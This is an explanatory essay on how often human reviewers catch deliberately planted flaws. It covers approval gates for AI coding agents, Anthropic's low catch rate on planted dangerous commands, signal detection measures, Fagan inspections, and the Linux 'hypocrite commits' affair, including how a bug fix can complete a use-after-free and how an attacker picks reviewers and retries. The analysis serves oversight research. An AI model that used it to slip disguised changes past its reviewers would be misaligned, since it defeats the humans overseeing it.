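# How reliably human reviewers catch planted flaws in code and documents

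## What a human approval gate is and how its catch rate is measured

A human approval gate is a step at which a person must approve work before it takes effect. Examples include an editor's sign-off and the review that many software teams require before new code goes live. These gates matter more now that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, prepare a growing share of the work that people review. Whether a gate protects anyone depends on how often the reviewer notices that something is wrong. The hardest problems to notice are probably well-disguised planted flaws, which are defects that an attacker, or an experimenter acting as one, deliberately puts into code or a document.

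Suppose an online shop's order form refuses surnames with an apostrophe. An employee hands the problem to Copilot cloud agent, an AI agent from the code-hosting company GitHub. Following the process in GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, the agent makes a branch, which is a parallel version of the shop's code, and rewrites a few lines there. It saves the rewrite as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files together with its author and date. Then it opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main code. A colleague reads the diff, the display of lines added and removed, and if she sees nothing wrong she approves the request and merges it. Merging puts the change into the main version, and from there it goes to customers. In many open-source projects, where strangers may propose changes, the person who merges is a maintainer, someone with authority to accept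 changes into the project. (GitHub keeps a public glossary of these words.)

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* instructs users to check the agent's pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work does not count, so someone else must approve it.

The same arrangement works for a hospital discharge note. A language model drafts the note, a physician reads, corrects and signs it, and it enters the patient's record.

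### Diffs, documents and permission prompts

Gates differ in what they show the reviewer and how long the reviewer spends on it. Someone reviewing a diff sees the changed lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around them, and can open the rest of the program if something seems off. The review may take minutes or most of an afternoon, depending on the size of the change. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 55% found large changes, or changes spread over many files, difficult to review.

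A document usually arrives as finished prose, with nothing to mark which sentences might be wrong. To check a claim, the reader has to compare it with something outside the text, such as a ledger or their memory of a consultation. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that editing one draft took a mean of 4.5 minutes in simulation. Omissions may be especially hard to spot in these drafts, because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

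A permission prompt asks a person to approve or reject a single action, such as running a command or modifying a file, before the agent proceeds. The decision can take a second or two, and the person often has little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products present these requests. Diff previews and plan outlines carry the most information, while most real prompts show a raw command on one line, which carries the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer can't detect a flaw inside the script from that prompt alone.

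Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful when approving an agent's actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The two checks also catch different problems. An agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the diff, so even a careful reviewer of the diff would miss it. A figure measured at one kind of gate therefore should not be applied to another without a reason to think it holds there.

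### Accidental and planted flaws

Most flaws are accidental. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 model-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from the drafts. Five deleted the invented procedures, but the least experienced left them in.

Nobody chose that splint to get it past a physician, and it stood out, at least to someone who knew what a splint would have been doing there. An attacker can choose the kind of defect, the file it sits in and the useful-looking change around it. He can also study what the project's reviewers have objected to before, write several versions and throw away those that look odd. So the attacker has often already checked a planted flaw for anything the reviewer might notice. Making the flaw look ordinary helps him, since 51%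 of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they find it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

For this reason, a catch rate measured on accidental flaws probably overstates how well the gate would catch an attacker's flaws. Experimenters also plant flaws deliberately, but some of these are blatant, so a low catch rate in an experiment does not always mean that reviewers missed the flaws because they were well disguised. Each result applies to flaws about as well hidden as the ones in that experiment.

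### How experimenters count catches

In daily work, a team can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate because it doesn't know the total number of flaws. It can count the flaws reviewers reported, but the ones they missed stay uncounted until they cause a failure, and some never do.

Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They take material they believe is sound, insert a defect in a known place, and give it to reviewers as ordinary work, preferably mixed with flawless items. The catch rate is the share of planted flaws that a reviewer reports or blocks. A miss is a planted flaw that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is an objection to something sound.

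*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a simple version of the method. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testing each person with one flaw is enough to estimate a large group's average catch rate, here to within about two percentage points either way, but it gives almost no information about any single tester.

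How much the reviewers know about the test can change the measured catch rate a good deal. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. This secrecy is useful because looking for a security hole that you know is there is a different task from ordinary code review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) asked 182 practitioners what they look for in a review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the questionnaire brought the subject up, 111 said that they always consider it.

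The experimenter also has to choose what counts as a catch. Suppose a reviewer sends back a flawed change because she dislikes the variable names. She has blocked the flaw without noticing it, and the author may fix the names and resubmit the change with the flaw intact. A strict experimenter counts a catch only if the reviewer points to the flaw. A permission prompt usually records only a yes or no, so the experimenter can't tell whether a reviewer refused because of the flaw or for an unrelated reason.

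### Unable to see, or unwilling to object

A reviewer may let a flaw through because the code looked fine to her, or because she had a doubt but decided it was too slight to hold up a colleague's work. Both are recorded as the same miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing from acting in its definition of human oversight, which requires people both to monitor a system and to intervene when necessary.

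Signal detection theory measures separately how well a reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones and how readily she objects. It assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some sound code looks strange and some flawed code looks clean. The reviewer objects when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed items and the average for sound ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, separating their ability to detect errors from their tendency to report them.

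Both quantities come from the catch rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound items to which the reviewer objects. The usual formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and flawed items:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from sound work. A positive *c* means the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means the reviewer objects readily.

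Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo each check the same 100 items, of which 5 contain a planted flaw and 95 are sound.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms, of 95 | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| Items approved, of 100 | 96 | 96 | 58 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% | 40% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 2.56 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
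| Threshold *c* | 1.03 | 1.35 | −0.29 |

Cleo has the best catch rate, but she is hardly better than Ben at telling flawed work from sound. She objects to nearly everything that makes her uneasy, so she catches four times as many flaws as he does but also sends back 38 sound items. Ada catches fewer flaws than Cleo, but 3 of her 4 objections are right. Only 4 of Cleo's 42 objections are right, so a colleague who received them would soon learn to ignore them.

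A test that scored only catches would rank Cleo first, but someone who rejected all 100 items without reading them would score even higher. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use signal detection theory to model checking tasks in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. Overall scores can also mislead in a less obvious way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh a hypothesis. When people saw a recommendation, they changed how much evidence they required before deciding, but the usual performance measures did not show this change.

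The right fix depends on whether Ben misses flaws or sees them and keeps quiet. Training or a clearer display might help him see more. If he already sees them, his employer would do better to make it easier for him to object. An attacker who makes a flaw look ordinary affects the reviewer's sensitivity, while a manager who complains about delays affects the threshold for objecting. Tiredness could plausibly affect either.

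Anthropic's announcement has no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 13.6% cannot be split in this way. Some testers may never have read the command, while others may have read and approved it because they were in a test environment with no code of their own to lose.

Five flaws are also too few to judge a real person by. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each flaw would still catch four or more about 19% of the time.

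### Why an approval percentage is not a catch rate

Companies that run approval gates usually know how often reviewers approve, because their software logs every click. They rarely know how many of the approved items were bad. Ada and Ben both approved 96 of 100 items, but Ada caught three times as many flaws. Because only five of the items were flawed, a reviewer who approved all 100 without reading them would have been right 95 times.

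If a share *p* of the items is flawed, the reviewer rejects a share *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F* of all items, where *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the share of sound items rejected. The log records only that total, not *p*, *H* or *F*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, which means they refuse thirty per thousand. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, those thirty might include it every time or never, so the 97% approval rate is consistent with a catch rate of either 100% or zero.

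Anthropic interprets such a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be right, and developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. But an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Planting a dangerous command showed how seldom the testers stopped one, which a log of approvals could not have shown.

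People disagree about how much an approval gate helps. Some think careful review removes most flaws. Others accept that review stops honest mistakes but doubt that it stops deceit, because a deceiver writes with the reviewer in mind. Anthropic argues that people should not have to approve every action, because an automated check catches more than a person clicking through prompts.

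## The view that careful review removes most flaws

People who trust careful review can point to formal inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the early 1970s. His 1976 article, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes four people going through a program together line by line, once for the detailed design and once for the code, which is far more laborious than reading a diff.

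### How a Fagan inspection works

Of the four, the designer planned the program, the coder wrote it, the tester will test it, and the moderator runs the inspection. Fagan wanted the moderator to have some training and preferably to come from an unrelated project.

The inspection starts with an overview, in which the designer explains the work to the others. A code inspection can skip this step, since the team already knows the design. Then everyone prepares alone, reading about 125 lines of code an hour. They also study the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often, and a checklist of clues for spotting them. One item on the checklist is whether a test for "on" should have been a test for "off".

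The team finds most of the errors in the third step, the meeting. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic, while the others ask questions. When they recognise an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reader carries on. The team doesn't try to work out fixes, because Fagan thought teams found more errors when they focused only on finding them. He limited meetings to two hours, after which teams tend to find fewer errors, and allowed two meetings a day.

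Afterwards the author corrects every error on the list and the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

At these speeds, inspecting a thousand lines of code requires eight hours of preparation and nearly seven hours of meetings from each person. For four people, that is about 59 hours, not counting corrections. Fagan argued that inspection still saved money because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project.

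His best result came from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. In a second case, from systems programming (operating systems and similar software), the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

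The formal procedure seems to have helped. In one comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser meeting without a trained moderator or checklists. Slow reading may matter less than Fagan's rules imply. Aetna's inspectors covered 539 statements an hour in code meetings, more than three times his standard pace, although business programs may just be easier to inspect.

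Both of Fagan's percentages probably overstate the catch rate, because he could count only errors that somebody eventually found. This matters a great deal for planted flaws, which an attacker wants to stay hidden until he uses them, though it may not matter much for ordinary mistakes in a business program.

The method also assumes that everyone in the room wants to find the errors. Since the reader is usually the coder, a coder who had planted a flaw would be the one explaining the code to the others.

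### Many eyes

Open-source developers are confident for a different reason, which is that many people examine their code. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that Linux, an operating system built by a loose group of volunteers, worked well because "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

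Raymond reasoned that people bring different knowledge and tools to a problem, so a bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another. Each extra tester or developer raises the chance that someone has the right knowledge and tools for the bug. The person who notices the bug doesn't have to be the one who understands or fixes it. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, describe this as an argument about developers combining their expertise.

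This view has simple arithmetic behind it. If each reader has a chance *h* of catching a flaw, and readers miss flaws independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* readers catches it is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. On this reasoning, four readers who each catch a third of flaws would together catch 80%, and ten would catch 98%.

It is doubtful, though, that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, and an attacker who disguises a flaw well makes it hard for every reader. Raymond was also thinking largely of people who run the software, hit a problem and then look for the cause. A planted flaw may cause problems only for its victims, so someone else would have to find it just by reading the code.

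### Experiments with known errors

Experimenters can avoid Fagan's counting problem by using programs whose errors they already know. Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, gave 59 experienced data-processing professionals a program with 63 statements and 15 known errors. Thirty-two of them tested it by running it, and half of those could also read its source code. The other 27 formed nine teams of three, whose members prepared separately and then met for up to 90 minutes to go through the code. Lott and Rombach (1996) give these details in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, which surveys four such experiments.

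On average, participants found five of the fifteen errors. The three-person teams did no better than the people who ran the program, and the teams took longer. If each member had an independent one-in-three chance of finding each error, a team should have found about 70% of them, so either the members overlooked the same errors or something went wrong in the meetings. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

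Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 42 advanced students and 32 professionals from NASA and a NASA contractor. The four short programs they used contained 34 errors, most made by the original programmers and the rest typical errors added by the experimenters. Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. In one method, they read the code, worked out what each part did, combined these into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. In the other two, they ran tests.

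Participants found 50% of the errors on average, and 54% when they read the code. Individuals found anywhere from none to all of a program's errors. The professionals found more errors by reading than by either kind of testing, but in an earlier experiment by William Hetzel, also covered in Lott and Rombach's survey, readers did worse than testers.

The professionals also overestimated their success, thinking they had found 75% of the errors when they had found 50%, although those who had read the code judged their own success better than those who had tested it. Years of experience made only a slight difference to how many errors someone found, and those who spent longer did not find more. The professionals averaged 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or about 80 lines an hour. This was slower than Fagan's inspectors, so haste does not explain the misses. Basili and Selby acknowledged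 that the lack of explanatory comments in the code may have caused some of them.

These figures, a third and a half, are for ordinary errors in short programs, and the participants knew their job was to find errors. Experiments with planted security vulnerabilities, most of them much more recent, use flaws closer to those an attacker would introduce.

In his textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers still recommended having people read code on every programming project, calling such methods "quite effective in finding errors." That is reasonable advice for a team that will test the program afterwards, since testing will have fewer errors left to find, but it is less reassuring if the reader is the last check before the code goes live.

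### Do reviewed projects have fewer security bugs?

If review removes flaws, projects that review more of their changes should have fewer security bugs. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, looked for this pattern in 2,881 GitHub projects. He counted a pull request as unreviewed if its creator merged it and nobody had commented on it. The projects had 464,280 issues, which are reports of bugs and other problems. He labelled about a thousand of them by hand and used these to train a neural network, which he then used to estimate how many of each project's issues concerned security.

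After adjusting for project differences such as size, age and popularity, Thompson found that ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7% more security bugs and 3% more issues overall. This fits the view that review removes flaws, but the effect is small, and half the projects had two unreviewed pull requests or fewer. The estimates are also rough, because the network's average error was about four percentage points and, by its estimate, only 4.5% of all issues concerned security.

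Thompson also studied projects that adopted review partway through their history. He concluded that adopting review may reduce security bugs in projects already prone to them, but may also increase the total number of issues people report.

Meneely and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Thompson's summary of their results, files that later needed a security fix had been through more reviews, with more reviewers, than other files, though fewer of the participants had experience with security. One possible reason is bystander apathy, where each reviewer assumes that another is looking closely. But developers may also ask for more reviews of files that are complicated or exposed to attack, and those files might have had even more vulnerabilities without the extra reviews.

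Neither result gives a catch rate, because the number of security bugs in a project depends on how many flaws its developers write as well as how many its reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 security flaws in one project and 5 of 25 in another. Both projects end up with 20 flaws, but the catch rates are 80% and 20%.

Records of the reviews themselves don't give a catch rate either. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects. The researchers identified 413 vulnerable changes among them, but nobody knows how many others there were. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. Researchers choose how many of each to include in such a comparison, so the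 ratio doesn't measure how often reviewers succeed, but the comparison can show what makes a miss more likely. Reviewers missed more when a change touched many files. More surprisingly, those with more reviewing experience also missed more, perhaps because they get the harder changes.

### Deterrence

A reviewer who misses many planted flaws might still discourage people from planting them. Each commit names its author, and most projects keep the record permanently. Someone who finds a planted flaw, even years after a colleague approved it, can look up who wrote it, and that employee could be fired or prosecuted.

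Suppose an attacker gains *G* if his flaw goes undetected and loses *L* if someone catches it and holds him responsible, which happens with probability *h*. On average, planting the flaw benefits him only if (1 − *h*)*G* is greater than *hL*. If *h* is one third, he should expect a net loss once *L* is more than twice *G*. A salaried programmer with a family and a reputation could easily lose that much, so even imperfect review might deter most insiders.

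The argument is weaker for a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, because a reviewer who spots one will usually ask for a correction, and the attacker can apologise and try again later. Projects have good reasons to tolerate mistakes, although this also protects people who make them on purpose. Fagan insisted that managers should never use inspection results to judge a programmer's performance, and a programmer who expects punishment for every error has less reason to help others find them.

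Deterrence also requires a real, identifiable person. Many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, as the person behind the xz-utils backdoor apparently did, and an AI agent has no career to lose. Even among employees, the effect of deterrence is hard to measure, because an attack that someone decides against leaves no trace.

### Flaws that stood for years

The main objection to trusting careful review is that serious flaws have survived for years in code that anyone could read. Heartbleed was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, and it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. A volunteer submitted the code containing the flaw, a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed and accepted it, and the flaw was in public releases for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Later that year, another researcher found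 Shellshock, a flaw that had been in Bash, a widely used command-line program, since 1989.

Errors can go unnoticed for years even in very short programs. The text formatter that Myers used, and later Basili and Selby, derives from a program that the computer scientist Peter Naur published in 1969. It was only a few dozen lines long, and Naur had written it using techniques for proving programs correct, but readers were still finding errors in it in 1975.

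These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that all bugs are shallow. They are weaker evidence against the claim that review removes most flaws, because the flaws that reviewers catch never become famous and nobody knows how many there are. Even if review does remove most flaws, an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

Defenders of review reply that hardly anyone had looked at the code. Millions of people relied on OpenSSL in 2014, but using a library doesn't require reading its code, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. Thompson's data suggest that much open-source code gets little attention. About 13% of the pull requests in his sample were merged without review. These tended to be large and accounted for 46% of all the lines changed in merged pull requests. Excluding one enormous project, the share is still about a third. Even when people did review, they often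 wrote little. In at least three quarters of the projects, the typical pull request received no comments on specific lines of code.

Defenders can add that review today is much lighter than what Fagan proposed. Thompson describes modern review as informal and limited to small sets of changes, and notes that teams also use it to share knowledge and agree on designs. Often there is no moderator, separate preparation or reading aloud. Fagan continued to defend the full method. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he maintained that inspections still improved quality and cut costs after thirty years.

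This reply is probably right about why many flaws survived, but it also limits how widely the view applies. Fagan's percentages came from teams who inspected both the design and the code, with the designer and the coder in the room. A single reviewer who approves a thousand-line pull request in an afternoon has no good reason to expect to catch 82% of its flaws.

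## The view that review stops mistakes but not deceit: the Linux "hypocrite commits"

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, argued that review would not protect a project against a deceiver, even when a change is small enough for the reviewer to read every line. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, a paper they later withdrew, they described "hypocrite commits", small patches (proposed code changes) that fix a minor fault while opening a serious security hole.

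### How a fix can complete a flaw

Many security holes need several conditions at once, and the code behind each condition may be in a different place. A use-after-free, for example, occurs when a program releases a piece of memory and then mistakenly uses it again, by which time an attacker may have put something else there. Code that contains the use but no earlier release does not yet have this flaw. Wu and Lu called such a case an "immature vulnerability", and their tools found more than 6,000 of the use-after-free kind in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

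An attacker can then look for a patch that supplies the missing condition while fixing a real bug. Suppose a function doesn't release some memory when an operation fails. This is a minor bug called a leak, and the usual fix is to add a line that releases the memory. But if another part of the program will still use that memory, the fix creates a use-after-free. The reviewer sees a leak and a sensible fix. To see the danger, she would have to know about code that the diff doesn't show, perhaps in a file that somebody else maintains.

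Wu and Lu thought Linux was especially open to this because anyone may send a patch and the kernel has about 30,000 modules, far more than one person can know. They also complained that maintainers refuse patches against faults that don't yet exist, which leaves the immature vulnerabilities in place. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel versions, disputed this, pointing to years of work on features that limit the damage when a bug occurs.

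Wu and Lu traced the origins of recorded kernel vulnerabilities and found that 9.8% were accidentally introduced by small patches meant to fix minor problems. One of these patches, which looked like routine cleanup after an error, created a use-after-free that lasted five years. To find out whether someone could do the same on purpose, Wu and Lu tried it on the kernel's maintainers without telling them.

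### Five patches under false names

In August 2020 the researchers emailed five patches to kernel maintainers from two Gmail accounts, under the names James Bond and George Acosta. The University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) reproduces the emails. Three of the patches dealt with reference counts, which track how many parts of a program are still using something.

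| Sent | Sender | Stated purpose | What it was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | Fix a reference count in firmware code | An ordinary fix, sent from the false account by mistake | Ignored |
| 9 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | A real bug | Refused because of the bug |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Add an error message | An attempted flaw that turned out to be valid code | Merged |
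| 20 August | George Acosta | Fix a reference count in a device driver | A real bug | Reviewer raised other problems; sender dropped it |
| 21 August | James Bond | Fix a reference count in flash-memory code | A real bug | Reviewer suggested a rearrangement; sender withdrew it |

*An update on the UMN affair* (Corbet, 2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, gives the same count: one stray fix, one failed attempt at a flaw and three real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of the three, though Corbet notes that "the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question." The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, later investigated and listed the same five emails in a report quoted in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021).

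The memory-leak patch failed review within about seven hours. Jiri Slaby, a maintainer, replied that it reminded him of a 2019 patch that maintainers had accepted and then had to remove. The 2019 patch had caused a use-after-free, and this one was almost the same.

The driver patch released a device just before an error message that used it. Dan Carpenter replied in under five hours. He pointed out a different use-after-free that was already on the same error path and listed several ways to tidy the function, but he did not mention the planted bug, one line away from where he was looking. One of his suggestions, moving the release to the end of the function, would probably have removed the planted bug without anyone noticing it.

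The flash-memory patch released a resource that another function already released. Miquel Raynal suggested putting the new releases together, which would probably have left the duplicate in place. The sender then wrote that he had rechecked the function and found his patch "meaningless". He apologized, and Raynal thanked him.

### The paper, the ban and the re-review

On 27 August, while two of the patches were still open, Wu wrote to the maintainers under his own name. He asked how they dealt with people who might plant bugs, but did not mention the test. Kroah-Hartman replied that reviewers are human and no process can prevent every miss. He said he trusted contributors to be around to fix their mistakes, not to get everything right.

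In November Lu announced on Twitter that a leading security conference had accepted the paper. *Retour sur l’affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l’Université du Minnesota* (gouttegd, 2022), a history of the affair in French, quotes the abstract, in which the researchers said they had introduced several exploitable bugs into the latest kernel "in a safe way". Other researchers protested, and in December Wu and Lu (2020) denied in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they had introduced or intended to introduce any bug.

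The ban came in April 2021, after Aditya Pakki, a doctoral student in the same group, sent a faulty patch. Pakki said he had used a new code-analysis tool, but Kroah-Hartman believed the patch was another round of the experiment. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject contributions from the university by default and listed 190 earlier ones for removal. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April, and the university identified the five patches the next day.

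The Advisory Board concluded that Pakki had acted in good faith. With help from other kernel developers, it also re-reviewed 435 commits associated with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
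| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The total is slightly uncertain, since gouttegd counted 442 patches in the report's own list. None of them was a planted flaw, but maintainers had accepted at least 64 faulty patches, about 15% of the total, and 39 of these were still wrong when the re-review began. These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the faulty patches that maintainers rejected, and many of the errors may have had nothing to do with security. They do show that review also lets through many honest mistakes.

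The affair also made maintainers more willing to object. Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer, wrote that he would be less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he did not know. Kroah-Hartman had at first suspected nearly all of the university's work, yet the Board found 80% of it correct. Such suspicion doesn't make hidden flaws any easier to see, and it makes contributing much harder for honest newcomers.

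### What Wu and Lu claimed

In the paper, Wu and Lu described sending a flawed patch and waiting for a maintainer to reply with something like "looks good". They would then immediately reveal the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. They wrote that in all three cases (the memory leak, the error message and the device driver), maintainers had confirmed that they would not go ahead with the flawed patch.

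The published emails do not show this happening even once. Slaby refused the memory-leak patch outright, and nobody answered Carpenter's criticisms of the driver patch. The only approval went to the error-message patch, which had no flaw. Its sender wrote back afterwards, but only to ask whether two calls were in the right order, and the maintainer, Herbert Xu, said he didn't think it mattered. The researchers explained later that they had realised the patch was valid and let the merge stand. (In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university wrote that all four of the study's patches had stopped at the review stage, which is wrong about this one.)

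So Wu and Lu never showed a maintainer approving a planted flaw. Readers of the paper could not have known this because it did not give the results of the three submissions, as Jones complained on his blog *The Shape of Code*. The emails do support the weaker claim that two competent reviewers read patches of one and three lines closely enough to suggest improvements, yet neither mentioned the planted bug.

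The paper reports catch rates of 19% to 57%, depending on the kind of code, but these are for accidental use-after-free bugs between 2015 and 2020. Wu and Lu divided the number of bugs that maintainers caught in review by that number plus the number merged and discovered later. They regarded the results as upper limits, since some merged bugs must still be undiscovered. Those limits are reasonable for bugs that somebody identified, but maintainers also stop bugs without identifying them, as they did with two of the three planted ones. The rates leave those bugs out, so the share that never reached the kernel could be higher than 57%.

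### What three patches can show

The three planted bugs are too few to establish a catch rate of either 100% or 33%.

If reviewers catch each planted flaw independently with probability *h*, they catch three out of three with probability *h*³. Reviewers who catch half of all planted flaws would catch all three one time in eight. The usual 95% range excludes any catch rate that would produce three catches out of three less than 2.5% of the time. Since 0.29³ is about 0.025, the range runs from 29% to 100%.

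With fewer catches, the calculation has to add up the ways of getting each result. For example, the lower limit for one catch is the *h* at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of catching one or more, and the upper limit is the *h* at which they would have a 2.5% chance of catching one or none.

How many catches there were depends on the definition:

| What counts as a catch | Catches, of 3 | Compatible catch rates |
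|---|---|---|
| The flaw did not reach the kernel | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| The reviewer identified the flaw, or gave advice that would have removed it | 2 | 9% to 99% |
| The reviewer identified the flaw | 1 | 1% to 91% |
| The reviewer worked out the flaw without having seen it before | 0 | 0% to 71% |

Identifying the flaw best matches what a reviewer is supposed to do. The strictest definition is perhaps unfair to Slaby, since remembering old mistakes is part of a maintainer's skill, but that definition matters when an attacker tries something new. Any catch rate between 29% and 71% is compatible with all four counts, so the episode cannot show whether reviewers catch most planted flaws.

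Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred planted flaws. The ranges in the table allow only for chance. Wu and Lu looked for complicated cases and chose them by hand, and a different attacker might have chosen easier or harder ones. They also sent only two sound patches, and nobody answered one of them. The study therefore gives no useful false-alarm rate, and the reviewers' sensitivity can't be calculated without one.

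### Whether malice leaves a mark

In the comments under Corbet's article, a reader posting as dsommers suggested that projects needed research on how to detect deliberate attempts. Al Viro (2021), a veteran kernel developer, questioned whether malicious intent mattered, since he saw no reason to think that being part of a plot gives a patch recognisable features. On this view, a planted bug is just as hard to see as an equally subtle accidental one. Viro thought studying what makes reviewers less strict with any patch would be more useful, but he said this would take real experimental design, valid statistics and a decent amount of data.

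The memory-leak patch comes close to a natural experiment on this point, and intent seems to have made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it. In 2019 somebody else sent almost the same code, apparently in good faith, and maintainers accepted it. The Minnesota researchers, unaware of the earlier patch, later sent theirs as a trap, and maintainers refused it because they had seen the code before.

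Reviewers can catch planted flaws less often than accidental ones even if Viro is right about any single patch, as he probably is. Suppose half of all accidental flaws are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 10%, so they catch 50% overall. An attacker who can tell the two kinds apart submits only subtle flaws, and reviewers catch 10% of those, even though each is no harder to see than an honest mistake of the same kind.

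The attacker can also largely choose his reviewer, because each part of the kernel has its own maintainers, and he can wait until that reviewer is busy. If one patch fails, he can send another, as Wu and Lu pointed out. Even if reviewers caught 80% of his flaws, three independent attempts would give him a 49% chance of getting at least one through. A failed attempt may do him little harm, judging by how politely Raynal accepted the apology for the flash-memory patch.

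Choosing well may be harder than this suggests, though. Wu and Lu said they had found and fixed more than a thousand kernel bugs, and they looked through about 200 candidates to find their three cases. One of the three was harmless, and another was a mistake that maintainers remembered. Attackers who know the code less well would presumably misjudge more often, unless they have better tools.

Reviewers might also find signs of malice outside the code. Both senders were strangers with free email addresses, and Kroah-Hartman noticed the alias James Bond ("Nice name..."), but he still treated the sender as an ordinary contributor. The type of sender is a weak clue anyway, since Wu and Lu found that individuals with no listed affiliation sent 9.4% of recent small patches and 11.1% of the small patches that introduced recorded vulnerabilities. A patient attacker can also earn a good reputation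 first, as the person behind the xz-utils backdoor did.

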